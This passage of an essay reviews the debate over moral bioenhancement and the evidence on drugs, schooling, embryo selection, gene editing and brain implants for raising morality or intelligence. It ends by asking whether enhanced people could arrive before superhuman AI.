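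The dispute depends on which kinds of research cognitive enhancement would speed up most. Suppose that at today's pace a world-destroying weapon is 20 years away and a working moral enhancer is 40 years away. Humanity would face the weapon unprotected for 20 years. If cognitive enhancement doubled the speed of all research, the weapon would arrive in 10 years and the enhancer in 20, so the dangerous period would last only 10 years. If it doubled the speed of weapons research alone, the period would grow to 30 years. Persson and Savulescu therefore have good reason to worry about which research the extra brainpower would be used for, but their argument doesn't justify a general slowdown.

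The philosopher Rakić, in *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm*, would allow cognitive enhancement only if it also makes people more moral. This would be hard to enforce, because a drug that helps a biologist design a vaccine would also help them design a plague. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) goes further and argues that the two kinds of enhancement can't be separated, because thinking well partly consists in having certain moral goods. But a person can become much better at molecular biology without becoming any kinder, even if the claim may be true of wisdom.

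Harris thinks cognitive enhancement makes moral drugs unnecessary. He argues that racism, for example, rests on false beliefs, so education and clear thinking can defeat it. Persson and Savulescu agree that both help, but suspect that hostility to outsiders often remains after false beliefs are corrected and returns when resources become scarce. They cite the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They also point out that Harris himself calls people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and that more knowledge does not cure this.

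### Freedom and compulsion

Harris's best-known objection is that moral bioenhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. He argues that people are free because they can know what is good and still not do it, and that a drug that made them always do what they knew to be good would leave them no choice.

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would not take away people's freedom on either of two views of free will. If people can be free even though prior causes determine everything they do, a moral enhancer merely causes them to do what they think is right more often. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, no drug could fully determine them either. An enhanced person would find murder unthinkable, as decent people do now, and nobody regards decent people as robots.

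This is a good answer about free will, but it doesn't settle whether governments may force people to take a drug. Someone whom the police hold down and inject loses a liberty even if the drug leaves his will intact. Rakić argues that moral enhancement should be voluntary because virtue has to be freely chosen. Elsewhere he accuses Persson and Savulescu of a "survival-at-any-cost bias", meaning that they let humanity's survival override everything else people value. Supporters of compulsion can answer that extinction would also end everyone's freedom. But that answer works only if compulsion would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, since a small reduction might not be worth permanently losing control over one's own mind.

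Rakić accepts that a small number of psychopaths could cause ultimate harm and that humanity will have to live with this possibility. His voluntary scheme would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the danger from rare individuals. A compulsory one would probably miss many of them too. In the earlier example of a million people who could each destroy the world, a programme has to reform about 999 in every 1,000. Reaching that many is hard. Nearly every government supports childhood vaccination, yet only about 85% of the world's infants received the full basic course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2024. Vaccinated people also protect their unvaccinated neighbours by breaking the chain of infection, but someone who avoids a moral enhancer stays just as dangerous however many others take it.

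A government could reach more people by tracking everyone, testing their blood and hunting down those who refused. But a government able to do that could probably catch most people preparing a biological attack without drugging anyone.

### Who would run the programme

If people are too immoral to handle nuclear weapons, they may also be too immoral to handle moral enhancement. Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that any institution that ran the programme would share the defects it was meant to cure. It could not wait for more moral people to design the rules, because nobody would become more moral until it acted. Persson and Savulescu recognize this difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping problem.

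Readers who commented on Andersson's article replied that people may be good enough most of the time and still fail catastrophically on rare occasions. If so, they could design a sensible programme during their better moments. Commenters also noted that smokers who want to quit already buy nicotine patches, and that people who see themselves as morally weak might similarly welcome help. Persson and Savulescu later described moral enhancement in much the same way, as a means of doing what one ought to do but finds hard.

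One commenter imagined the enhancer spreading through the job market, as hospitals, banks and police forces came to prefer applicants who had taken it. Ambitious people would then take it even if they thought they were already moral enough. Another replied that employers might prefer loyalty to concern for humanity, while voters might prefer patriotism and governments the right ideology. Using the enhancer as a job qualification looks most promising for a few sensitive jobs. The United States already monitors the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and it could require a proven treatment for anyone who handles missiles or dangerous viruses, though this would not affect someone working alone in a private laboratory.

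The circularity is therefore more a practical obstacle than a logical one. It is most serious for dictators and national leaders, who have no employer to impose conditions on them and who Clark thought needed treatment most.

### The danger of strengthening one motive

Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, doubts that any drug could directly produce better moral judgment. He accepts that the idea of remodelling people to think like a great environmental campaigner is coherent, but he expects real enhancers to strengthen some moral traits out of balance with others. So he thinks attempts to improve moral motivation significantly would almost inevitably make people morally worse. For example, someone with greatly increased sympathy might do anything to help a suffering person in front of them while neglecting millions they cannot see.

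Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen the sense of justice along with altruism, partly for this reason. A stronger sense of justice would keep anger in proportion to the offence and limit favouritism towards relatives. They admit that developing such methods carries risks, but reply that cognitive enhancement does too. Their proposal requires a treatment that adjusts at least two motives in the right proportion, which is harder to find than one that strengthens only one.

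According to Time's *Request for Survival*, Koestler blamed humanity's worst violence on unselfishness, the capacity to lose oneself in something larger. People who kill for a cause often sacrifice their own interests to it. A drug that made members of a doomsday cult more devoted and more willing to act on their moral beliefs could make them more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu assume that people mostly know what is right but lack the will to do it, yet the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo do not seem to have lacked will.

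Reducing aggression could also make people less willing to use force when it is needed. Harris and the philosopher Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on an airliner in 2009, would have acted if a drug had made him more averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to fight a terrorist. Harris and Chan's evidence came from imaginary dilemmas about harming innocent people, so it is weak evidence about whether people would stop an attacker.

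The word "moral" is itself open to dispute. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that if any chemical that makes people behave in ways we like counts as a moral enhancer, so do alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana. For preventing catastrophe, the label matters far less than whether any drug makes dangerous people much less dangerous.

### Serotonin and the price of hurting someone

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested this more directly than most researchers have, by paying people to inflict real pain. They gave 89 healthy volunteers a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin's action in the brain. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks would go to the volunteer in half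 the conditions and to an anonymous stranger in the others. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

Leaving aside an adjustment for people's special dislike of losses, they modelled the value of accepting a deal as

(1 − *κ*) × extra money − *κ* × extra shocks,

where *κ* measures aversion to harm. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a *κ* close to 1 would give up large sums to prevent a single one.

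On the placebo, volunteers behaved as if sparing a stranger a shock was worth 44p and sparing themselves one was worth 35p. On citalopram, the figures were 73p and 60p. Over the whole experiment, volunteers on the drug chose 35 fewer shocks for strangers and 30 fewer for themselves than those on the placebo. The drug seems to have made them more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, without increasing how much they favoured others over themselves. In a parallel experiment with 86 people, those who took levodopa, which raises dopamine, chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than those on the placebo.

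A rise of about two-thirds in the price people demand for hurting someone is a large effect for a single pill. But it changes a person's decision only if their expected gain lies between the old price and the new one. For example, it would stop someone from giving a shock for 50p but not for £5. It would probably come nowhere near stopping someone who believes that killing everyone will save their souls.

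Ordinary prescriptions provide a rough test outside the laboratory. In 2015, Yasmina Molero and colleagues compared how often the same people in Sweden were convicted of violent crimes while on and off antidepressants that raise serotonin. Convictions were about 43% more frequent during treatment among those aged 15 to 24, with no clear difference at older ages. The study gives no sign that taking these drugs for years makes the public safer, but it doesn't prove that they cause violence, because people may start taking them when their lives are going badly.

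### Oxytocin and one's own side

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and the bond between mother and baby, was once the most celebrated candidate for a drug to make people more moral. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, men played a trust game. An investor chose how much money to give a stranger, who received a larger sum and could return any amount. Of the investors who sniffed oxytocin, 45% handed over everything, compared with 21% of those who sniffed a placebo.

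Other researchers struggled to repeat this. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues had reported a large effect of oxytocin on trust, measured by whether participants sealed an envelope of confidential information or left it open, but in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015) they twice failed to reproduce it. A review described in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* had counted six failures to replicate the 2005 result by 2015. In 2020 a team that included the senior researcher on the original study ran a much larger experiment and gave up the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Declerck, Boone and colleagues, who were members of that team, wrote in *What makes us trust another person?* that nobody yet understands enough about how, why and when oxytocin works to predict its effects.

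The large experiment had hinted that oxytocin affects people who trust others little, and the same group has now confirmed it. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues report a preregistered study of 359 such men, in which the hormone increased trusting behaviour by roughly 15%. This is much better evidence than most of the field has produced. However, the study measured whether men trust others, not whether they are trustworthy, and trust can also serve harmful groups such as cults, which depend on trusting recruits.

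Oxytocin may also increase concern for the wrong people. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* concludes that in humans it strengthens concern for one's own group and leaves concern for outsiders unchanged. In one experiment, Dutch participants who had taken it liked other Dutch people more. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* describes similar results, along with one study in which it increased empathy for outsiders in pain. Persson and Savulescu think that narrow loyalty is the main defect of human morality, so by their account a drug that usually strengthened it would make people less moral.

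### Medication for attention deficit and crime

The most impressive real-world evidence comes from drugs developed for other purposes. Stimulants such as methylphenidate help people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to concentrate and control their impulses. In 2012 Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues used national registers to follow 25,656 Swedes with ADHD. Men's crime rate was 32% lower while they were on medication than while they were off it, and women's was 41% lower. In a 2016 study of 22,275 released Swedish prisoners, Zheng Chang and colleagues found 38% less violent reoffending during periods on stimulants.

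Comparing people with themselves rules out differences in upbringing or genes, but someone may begin treatment just as he finds a job or stops drinking. In 2025, Le Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by using the records of 148,581 people to imitate a randomized trial. Those who started medication were 13% less likely to commit a first offence, and those with earlier offences committed 25% fewer new ones. The benefit looks real but smaller than the first study suggested.

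These drugs mainly prevent impulsive acts by people who have trouble controlling themselves. A terrorist who spends years growing bacteria can control himself, and better concentration would help him. Even if a similar drug cut every would-be attacker's chance of acting by 38%, humanity would still have practically no hope of surviving a century in the example of a million people able to destroy the world. If only a thousand of them were dangerous, the drug would raise the chance of survival from about 90% to 94%. A moderately effective drug could therefore be useful once other measures had removed most of the danger.

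### MDMA and psilocybin

Recent interest has moved to psychedelics and related drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, including Savulescu, 2025) sets out a plan to review the ethical arguments for and against using them to make people more moral. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* proposes these drugs as a voluntary aid to moral self-improvement, combined with therapy or spiritual practice, and leaves aside forced treatment of violent psychopaths.

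MDMA, or ecstasy, makes people feel close to others. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* (Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues, 2025) combined the placebo-controlled experiments on healthy people. Across four studies with 102 participants, the drug increased the empathy people reported feeling for someone in a photograph by 0.29 standard deviations, but didn't improve their understanding of what that person was feeling. In nine studies with 294 participants, it made people 0.24 standard deviations worse at recognizing fear in a face. People who feel warmer towards others but are worse at noticing their fear may not treat them any better.

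The feeling may also not lead to helping. *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour* (2026) reports an experiment that used rats' dislike of water to test whether they would help one another. The two highest doses of MDMA stopped them from helping altogether, and the lowest had no effect. The researchers had reason to expect more helping, since MDMA makes rats more sociable, but rats are a poor guide to human morality. For humans, *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* finds that the drug's benefits depend closely on the accompanying therapy and do not carry over to unsupervised use.

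Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, could be more practical because one dose might have lasting effects. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which 30 healthy people took 25 mg, 30 took 10 mg and 29 took a placebo. After 85 days, participants rated how much their concern for others had changed, on a scale from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average rating was 0.66 in the high-dose group, 0.53 in the low-dose group and 0.15 in the placebo group.

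On a standard personality test, however, neither dose changed agreeableness, the trait that covers kindness and cooperation, any more than the placebo did. Concern for society and the planet is closer to what Persson and Savulescu hope for, but at 85 days neither dose group reported a clearly greater increase in it than the placebo group. The placebo was starch, so most people could probably tell whether they had taken a psychedelic, and those who had may have expected to feel transformed. The trial also excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric disorder. An experiment summarized in *Catalyst for change* did measure moral choices, and in it psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not change moral decisions.

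### Genetic changes

A genetic change could last a lifetime, and nobody would have to remember to take a pill. Twin studies suggest that genes influence moral behaviour. In 2007 Björn Wallace and colleagues had Swedish twins decide whether to reject unfair offers of money, and estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40% of the variation in their answers.

Researchers know that genes affect antisocial behaviour, but they know little about which ones to change. In 2022 the Broad Antisocial Behavior Consortium combined genetic data from about 85,000 people and found its first reliable links with antisocial behaviour, all in a single gene. The many other variants involved probably have tiny effects, and some may influence useful traits such as boldness. Testing a combination of changes on children responsibly would take decades, because researchers would have to see how the children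 behaved as adults. Some parents might also refuse the changes for fear that a gentler child would lose out to tougher ones. Even a perfect genetic treatment that began in 2030 would leave nearly all the adults running governments and laboratories in 2050 unchanged.

### How large an effect would be enough

None of these treatments comes close to the thousandfold reduction that humanity might need if a million people could each destroy the world. If willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve, as assumed for schooling, that reduction would require a shift of about 1.25 standard deviations. The effect of MDMA on empathy is less than a quarter of that. Even if its effect on willingness to kill were as large, it would reduce the number of extremely dangerous people by only about three-quarters, and it would wear off within hours. Researchers have tested most of these drugs on healthy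 volunteers, and have no evidence that they would change a committed mass murderer.

Persson and Savulescu could fairly reply that they asked for research, not for doctors to prescribe existing drugs. In 2012 they wrote that the field was tiny and only a few years old, and that researchers might never find a precise enough method. In the fourteen years since, better experiments have mostly weakened the claims for oxytocin without producing a stronger candidate. A future drug might still do far more, but nobody can count on one being found.

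Clark's leaders are still the group in which a modest effect could matter most. Suppose nuclear-armed leaders create a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, and a drug could cut that risk by 40%. Humanity's chance of surviving a century would rise from about 37% to 55%, and only a few dozen people and their successors would have to take the drug. But no experiment has tested whether any drug makes a leader less likely to start a war, and if Pribram was right, calming people down would not address the main cause.

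As with moral education, every nuclear-armed country would have to take part, or the gentler ones might tempt a rival to attack. Governments would need a treaty and some way to check that foreign leaders were taking the drug. This would be much harder than counting missiles, and rivals who trusted each other enough to accept such checks could probably agree to dismantle the missiles instead.

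## How far human intelligence can be raised

Intelligence is easier to measure than morality, since researchers who test a moral drug have to argue about what counts as an improvement. Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in six scores above 115, and one in 740 above 145. The tests leave out much of what good judgment requires, but they predict how well people do at school and work. Researchers can also use them to compare methods as different as schooling, pills and gene editing.

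Some methods raise average intelligence but do little for the highest scores. Others might produce a few people more intelligent than anyone alive today. People who hope greater intelligence will save humanity mostly want the second result, because they think the hardest problems are beyond today's best researchers.

### Schooling

Governments can already raise intelligence test scores by keeping children in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. Clever pupils tend to stay in education longer, so comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate education's effect. The paper therefore included only studies that addressed this problem.

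Some of the studies tested people when they were young and again as adults, then compared those who had the same early score but different amounts of education. They found a gain of 1.2 IQ points for each extra year. Other studies used changes in compulsory schooling laws. Norway added two years in the 1960s, but some districts did it before others, so researchers could compare young men who differed in little except where and when they grew up. On average, studies of such reforms found a gain of 2.1 points per year of schooling, with no sign that it faded by about the age of 70.

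The largest estimate, 5.2 points, came from studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school. It is the least useful here because many of their tests covered material that schools teach directly, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

The figure for higher education is probably too high as well. A test at age ten is an imperfect measure of intelligence at 18. If two people had the same score at ten and only one went to university, that person was probably already more intelligent by 18, and the comparison wrongly credits university with the difference. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this and for a crude adult test in data on people born in Britain in 1970. The gain fell to 0.4 points for each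 year of higher education.

Schooling may also improve particular skills more than general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at age 70. Education was associated with better specific skills, but not with a higher general factor, which links performance on all the tests. Better skills are valuable, but they give less reason than better general ability would to expect better answers to a completely new kind of problem.

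Average IQ scores rose by nearly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, perhaps partly because people spent longer in school. The rise has not continued everywhere. In 2018, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores in Norway had fallen among men born after about 1975, even when they compared brothers.

School reforms do least for the most able pupils. A law that raises the leaving age affects pupils who would otherwise have left, and most future scientists would have stayed anyway. Removing lead, which damages children's brains, has a similar limit. In a discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), one reader claimed that a charity can do this for less than a dollar per IQ point gained. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI safety researcher who now promotes research on raising intelligence, agreed that this would be a fantastic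 use of money if true, but replied that lead can't be removed from the environment twice.

### Brain training

Companies sell games that are supposed to strengthen memory, attention and reasoning, and people do get better at the games. Psychologists call it near transfer when practice also helps with closely related tasks, and far transfer when it helps with very different ones. Only far transfer would make someone more intelligent in general.

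Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarized meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and games involving physical exercise. The average far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the training, was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two IQ points. It fell to zero when they counted only studies that gave the comparison group some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The other activity matters because people who expect to improve often try harder on the second test, and a comparison group that does nothing has no reason to expect improvement.

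The newest meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that training people to keep updating the contents of their memory improved their results on other kinds of test by 0.12 standard deviations. Practice at simply holding items in memory had almost no such effect. But Fu and colleagues did not require studies to give their comparison groups an activity, and their figure matches the one Gobet and Sala found before making their corrections.

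A recent trial avoided this weakness. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, asked 103 healthy people aged 60 to 84 to use a commercial brain-training app or play ordinary card and board games, such as solitaire, for three months. The brain-training group improved at every exercise in the app, but on separate tests of memory, speed, attention and language they improved no more than the group that played ordinary games.

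### Stimulants

Stimulants work within an hour or two, and many people already take them. According to *Beyond attention* (2026), 14% of respondents in the latest global survey had used drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their thinking, up from 5% in 2015.

Drugs taken to improve thinking have only a small effect on healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and by about twice that on tests of recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. An earlier review of 48 studies, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, also found modest benefits and suggested that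 users may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for better thinking.

Small gains on laboratory tests may not help with real work. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports an experiment in which 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them a day later. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third didn't take it. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, respectively, and differences this small could be due to chance. However, with about 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Roberts and colleagues report.

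Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) found a more worrying result with a harder task in *Not so smart?*. Forty adults solved puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Trying items at random works badly, because each choice affects which others will fit. Each participant did the task on methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo, in separate sessions at least a week apart.

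The participants worked harder when they took the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent about half a minute longer on each puzzle than they did on the placebo, and moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times. But they solved no more puzzles, the knapsacks they submitted were worth slightly less, and each move added less value. Their first attempts were also more random. People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on methylphenidate, while weaker players often improved. The experiment was small and used a single kind of puzzle, but its results don't support the hope that a pill will help the best scientists think better.

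### Choosing among embryos

One reason to expect little from simple treatments is that a small change to the brain that made people smarter without drawbacks would probably have evolved already. Enthusiasts call this Algernon's law, after a story about a mouse whose surgically increased intelligence does not last. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) lists several ways around it. For example, a brain that needs more energy was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but it would hardly matter now. Evolution also never finishes removing slightly harmful mutations, so everyone carries a different mixture of helpful and harmful variants, and parents could choose an embryo with a better mixture than most.

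Laboratories compare embryos using polygenic scores. Researchers examine the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each of many genetic variants is associated with higher or lower test results. The association with any one variant is tiny. The laboratory multiplies each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the embryo carries (none, one or two) and adds up the products to get the embryo's score.

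Suppose that the score explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ between people. Predicted IQs then have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*² across the population. Embryos from the same parents vary less, because only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families, so the standard deviation among them is 15 × √(*R*²/2). If a couple implants the best of *n* embryos instead of a random one, the expected gain is

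*E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2),

where *E*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten embryos and a score that explains 5% of the differences, the gain is a little over 3.6 IQ points.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 33% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
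| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 18.8 |

The most famous estimate, in the last column, comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). It gives a gain of 11.5 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, which parents could achieve only once scientists understood the genetics of intelligence much better. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit at nine points for selection on the common variants that standard DNA tests read, which he estimates can explain at least 33% of the differences in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen cites an existing genetic score that explains a little over 12%.

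All these figures may be too high for embryos, because scores usually predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. One reason is that parents' genes also affect the home they provide, and another is that some variants are more common in better-off groups. If a score explained half as much of the variation between siblings as between strangers, the gain would fall by about 30%. Scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, because most of the volunteers in the original studies were European.

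In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from the DNA of real people and expected the top-scoring one to be about 2.5 IQ points above the average. They also examined 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them, and genetic scores predict height much better than they predict intelligence.

Companies already sell embryo screening for intelligence. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics had offered to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and spoke of a gain of more than six IQ points. By the formula above, a score that explained just over 5% of the differences in IQ would produce that gain, so the promise was plausible. But few couples will ever have 100 embryos, and the same score would give a couple with five embryos less than three points. Heliospect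 has since become Herasight, which says it has tested its scores on siblings. A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, began to offer embryo rankings that included IQ in 2025, for about $6,000. No company has published intelligence test results for the children whose parents used these rankings, and most of these children are still too young for the results to mean much.

British clinics may not choose embryos by predicted intelligence, although some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence in different surveys. Shulman and Bostrom point out that public approval of in vitro fertilization (IVF) was also low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose dramatically.

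If every child in a country gained 3.6 IQ points, the number with an IQ above 145 would slightly more than double. But fewer than 3% of American babies are born through IVF, and if only their parents used embryo selection, the number above 145 would rise by about 3%. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

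Much larger gains would require many rounds of selection without waiting for children to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Each round might take months rather than the roughly 25 years of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom put the maximum gain at 65 IQ points after five rounds and 130 after ten.

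Benson-Tilsen's survey covers this and about a dozen other methods. He aims to produce many people seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 205, higher than any score on Ashby's chart. His summary table compares the methods, but he warns that he made up the numbers, so it is evidence only of his opinion.

His calculation for genetic methods is easier to check. He thinks selection in the laboratory could raise a cell's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about one-third with IQ, so he expects IQ to rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Even this is less than half his target for parents of average intelligence. The calculation also assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived. That assumption isn't absurd,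 because breeders have pushed animals and crops well beyond their ancestors' range, but breeders could discard the failures.

He thinks we understand well enough which genes to choose. The main obstacle is that a fertilized egg also carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and nobody knows how to give the right marks to a human cell that has gone through rounds of selection in a dish. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but they are much further behind in humans. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs that carried the DNA of skin cells. About 9% of them developed for roughly six days after fertilization, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

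Gene editing would change the variants directly. In January 2025 Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell, Loïc Yengo and Julian Savulescu, who also argues for moral bioenhancement, published the first calculations of the effects of editing many variants in an embryo. They found that a fairly small number of edits could in theory greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions. They expected such editing to become feasible within three decades.

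Their calculations concern disease, and intelligence would be harder to change by editing because each variant has such a small effect on it. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, for instance, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits. Some edits would also be wasted, because a variant associated with high scores may only lie near the one that causes them.

Even one edit can seriously damage an embryo's DNA. In 2020 Dieter Egli and colleagues used CRISPR, the standard editing tool, to cut a gene in human embryos, and found that the embryos often lost part or all of the chromosome carrying it. Newer tools change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, which should be safer, but no one has shown that they can make dozens of changes in an embryo without harming it. An error would be present in every cell of the child, who could not have agreed to the risk. A reader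 of *New cause area* also worried that genes for high intelligence might increase the risk of mental illness. Benson-Tilsen replied that the genetic evidence mostly suggests the opposite, with a slight link to autism as the main exception.

The only gene-edited children known to the public were born in China, where the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had altered twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 75 prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator since 2015 from considering trials that would do this. In May 2025 three international associations of gene and cell therapists called for a ten-year moratorium. But later that year an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised $30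 million from investors to study embryo editing for preventing disease.

Many people object to the aim as well as the methods. Several readers of *New cause area* associated it with eugenics, and one argued that the technology's developers will not control how governments use it. If one nation adopted it and a neighbour banned it, the first might treat the second as inferior. Benson-Tilsen opposes any pressure on parents and wants the technology to be cheap and available to everyone. He expects the children to vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others. That is reasonable if millions of families share a modest gain, but not if he reaches his own target, because a group with an average IQ near 205 would be very easy to distinguish.

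### Brain implants

Brain implants already help some patients speak or use a computer. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease could talk through a computer connected to 256 electrodes in his brain. The computer identified the words he was trying to say with about 97% accuracy. By early 2026, about twenty people had received an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and those with paralysis could use theirs to move a cursor, play games and browse the internet.

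In these cases, the patient's brain already does the difficult part of deciding on a word or a movement, and the implant reads the signals that no longer reach the muscles. A healthy person gains very little from this. In a 2023 Stanford study, another patient's implant produced 62 words a minute, a record at the time, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160.

An implant would have to improve the thinking itself to raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do this, because nobody knows how to write a program whose signals would help neurons solve a problem. He is more hopeful about adding connections between distant parts of one brain, or between two people's brains, and letting the neurons learn to use them. He guesses that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000,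 and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.

In 2023 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported that electrical implants deep in the brain helped five people with lasting brain injuries complete a test of attention about 32% faster. The treatment seems to have partly restored an ability that injury had reduced. The result is weak evidence about whether stimulation could take a healthy brain beyond its normal range, and the risks of brain surgery are a good reason not to test this on healthy people.

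### Whether the children would arrive too late

A couple who choose an embryo now will have a child in 2027, and the child might begin research in about 2052. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, the child will still be a baby. Even if governments followed the AI Futures Project's recommendation and held superintelligence back until 2040, the child would be only about 13. Repeated selection and editing would take longer, because scientists have not yet made them work.

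This delay matters a great deal to the idea's keenest supporters, because many of them want enhanced researchers to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, invites biologists, investors and regulators to help, and suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might be enough.

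Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods would be almost useless if superhuman AI arrived within fifteen years, but he says nobody should be very confident that it will. If the chance of its arrival is 5% a year, there is about a 28% chance that it will not have arrived after 25 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to about 7%.

He also argues that speeding up the research is worthwhile even if it will probably come too late. Suppose that enhanced people would be ready to prevent a catastrophe in fifty years, and that more funding could reduce this to forty. If the AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the funding raises the chance that enhanced people are ready first from 7.7% to 12.9%, a gain of about five percentage points. If the annual chance is 10%, the gain is about one point. Even a one-point reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth a large sum.

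The calculation favors his side because it assumes that AI would certainly cause a catastrophe if it came first, and that the enhanced people would certainly prevent one. If each assumption had only an even chance of being true, the gain would be a quarter as large. The calculation also gives AI the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, which leaves a fair chance that it arrives very late. Someone who is almost sure that superhuman AI will come by 2040 should expect almost no gain from an enhanced child born in 2027.

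Benson-Tilsen's first priority is therefore a long pause in AI development, and he sees enhancement as a way to use the time. The two proposals fit together well, because a pause with no plan for ending it safely might only postpone the danger. But the pause would have to last at least 25 years, and probably much longer for the stronger methods. One of his readers preferred building a safe AI first and then using it to develop human enhancement quickly. Today's researchers would then have to solve the problem that Benson-Tilsen wants smarter people to work on.

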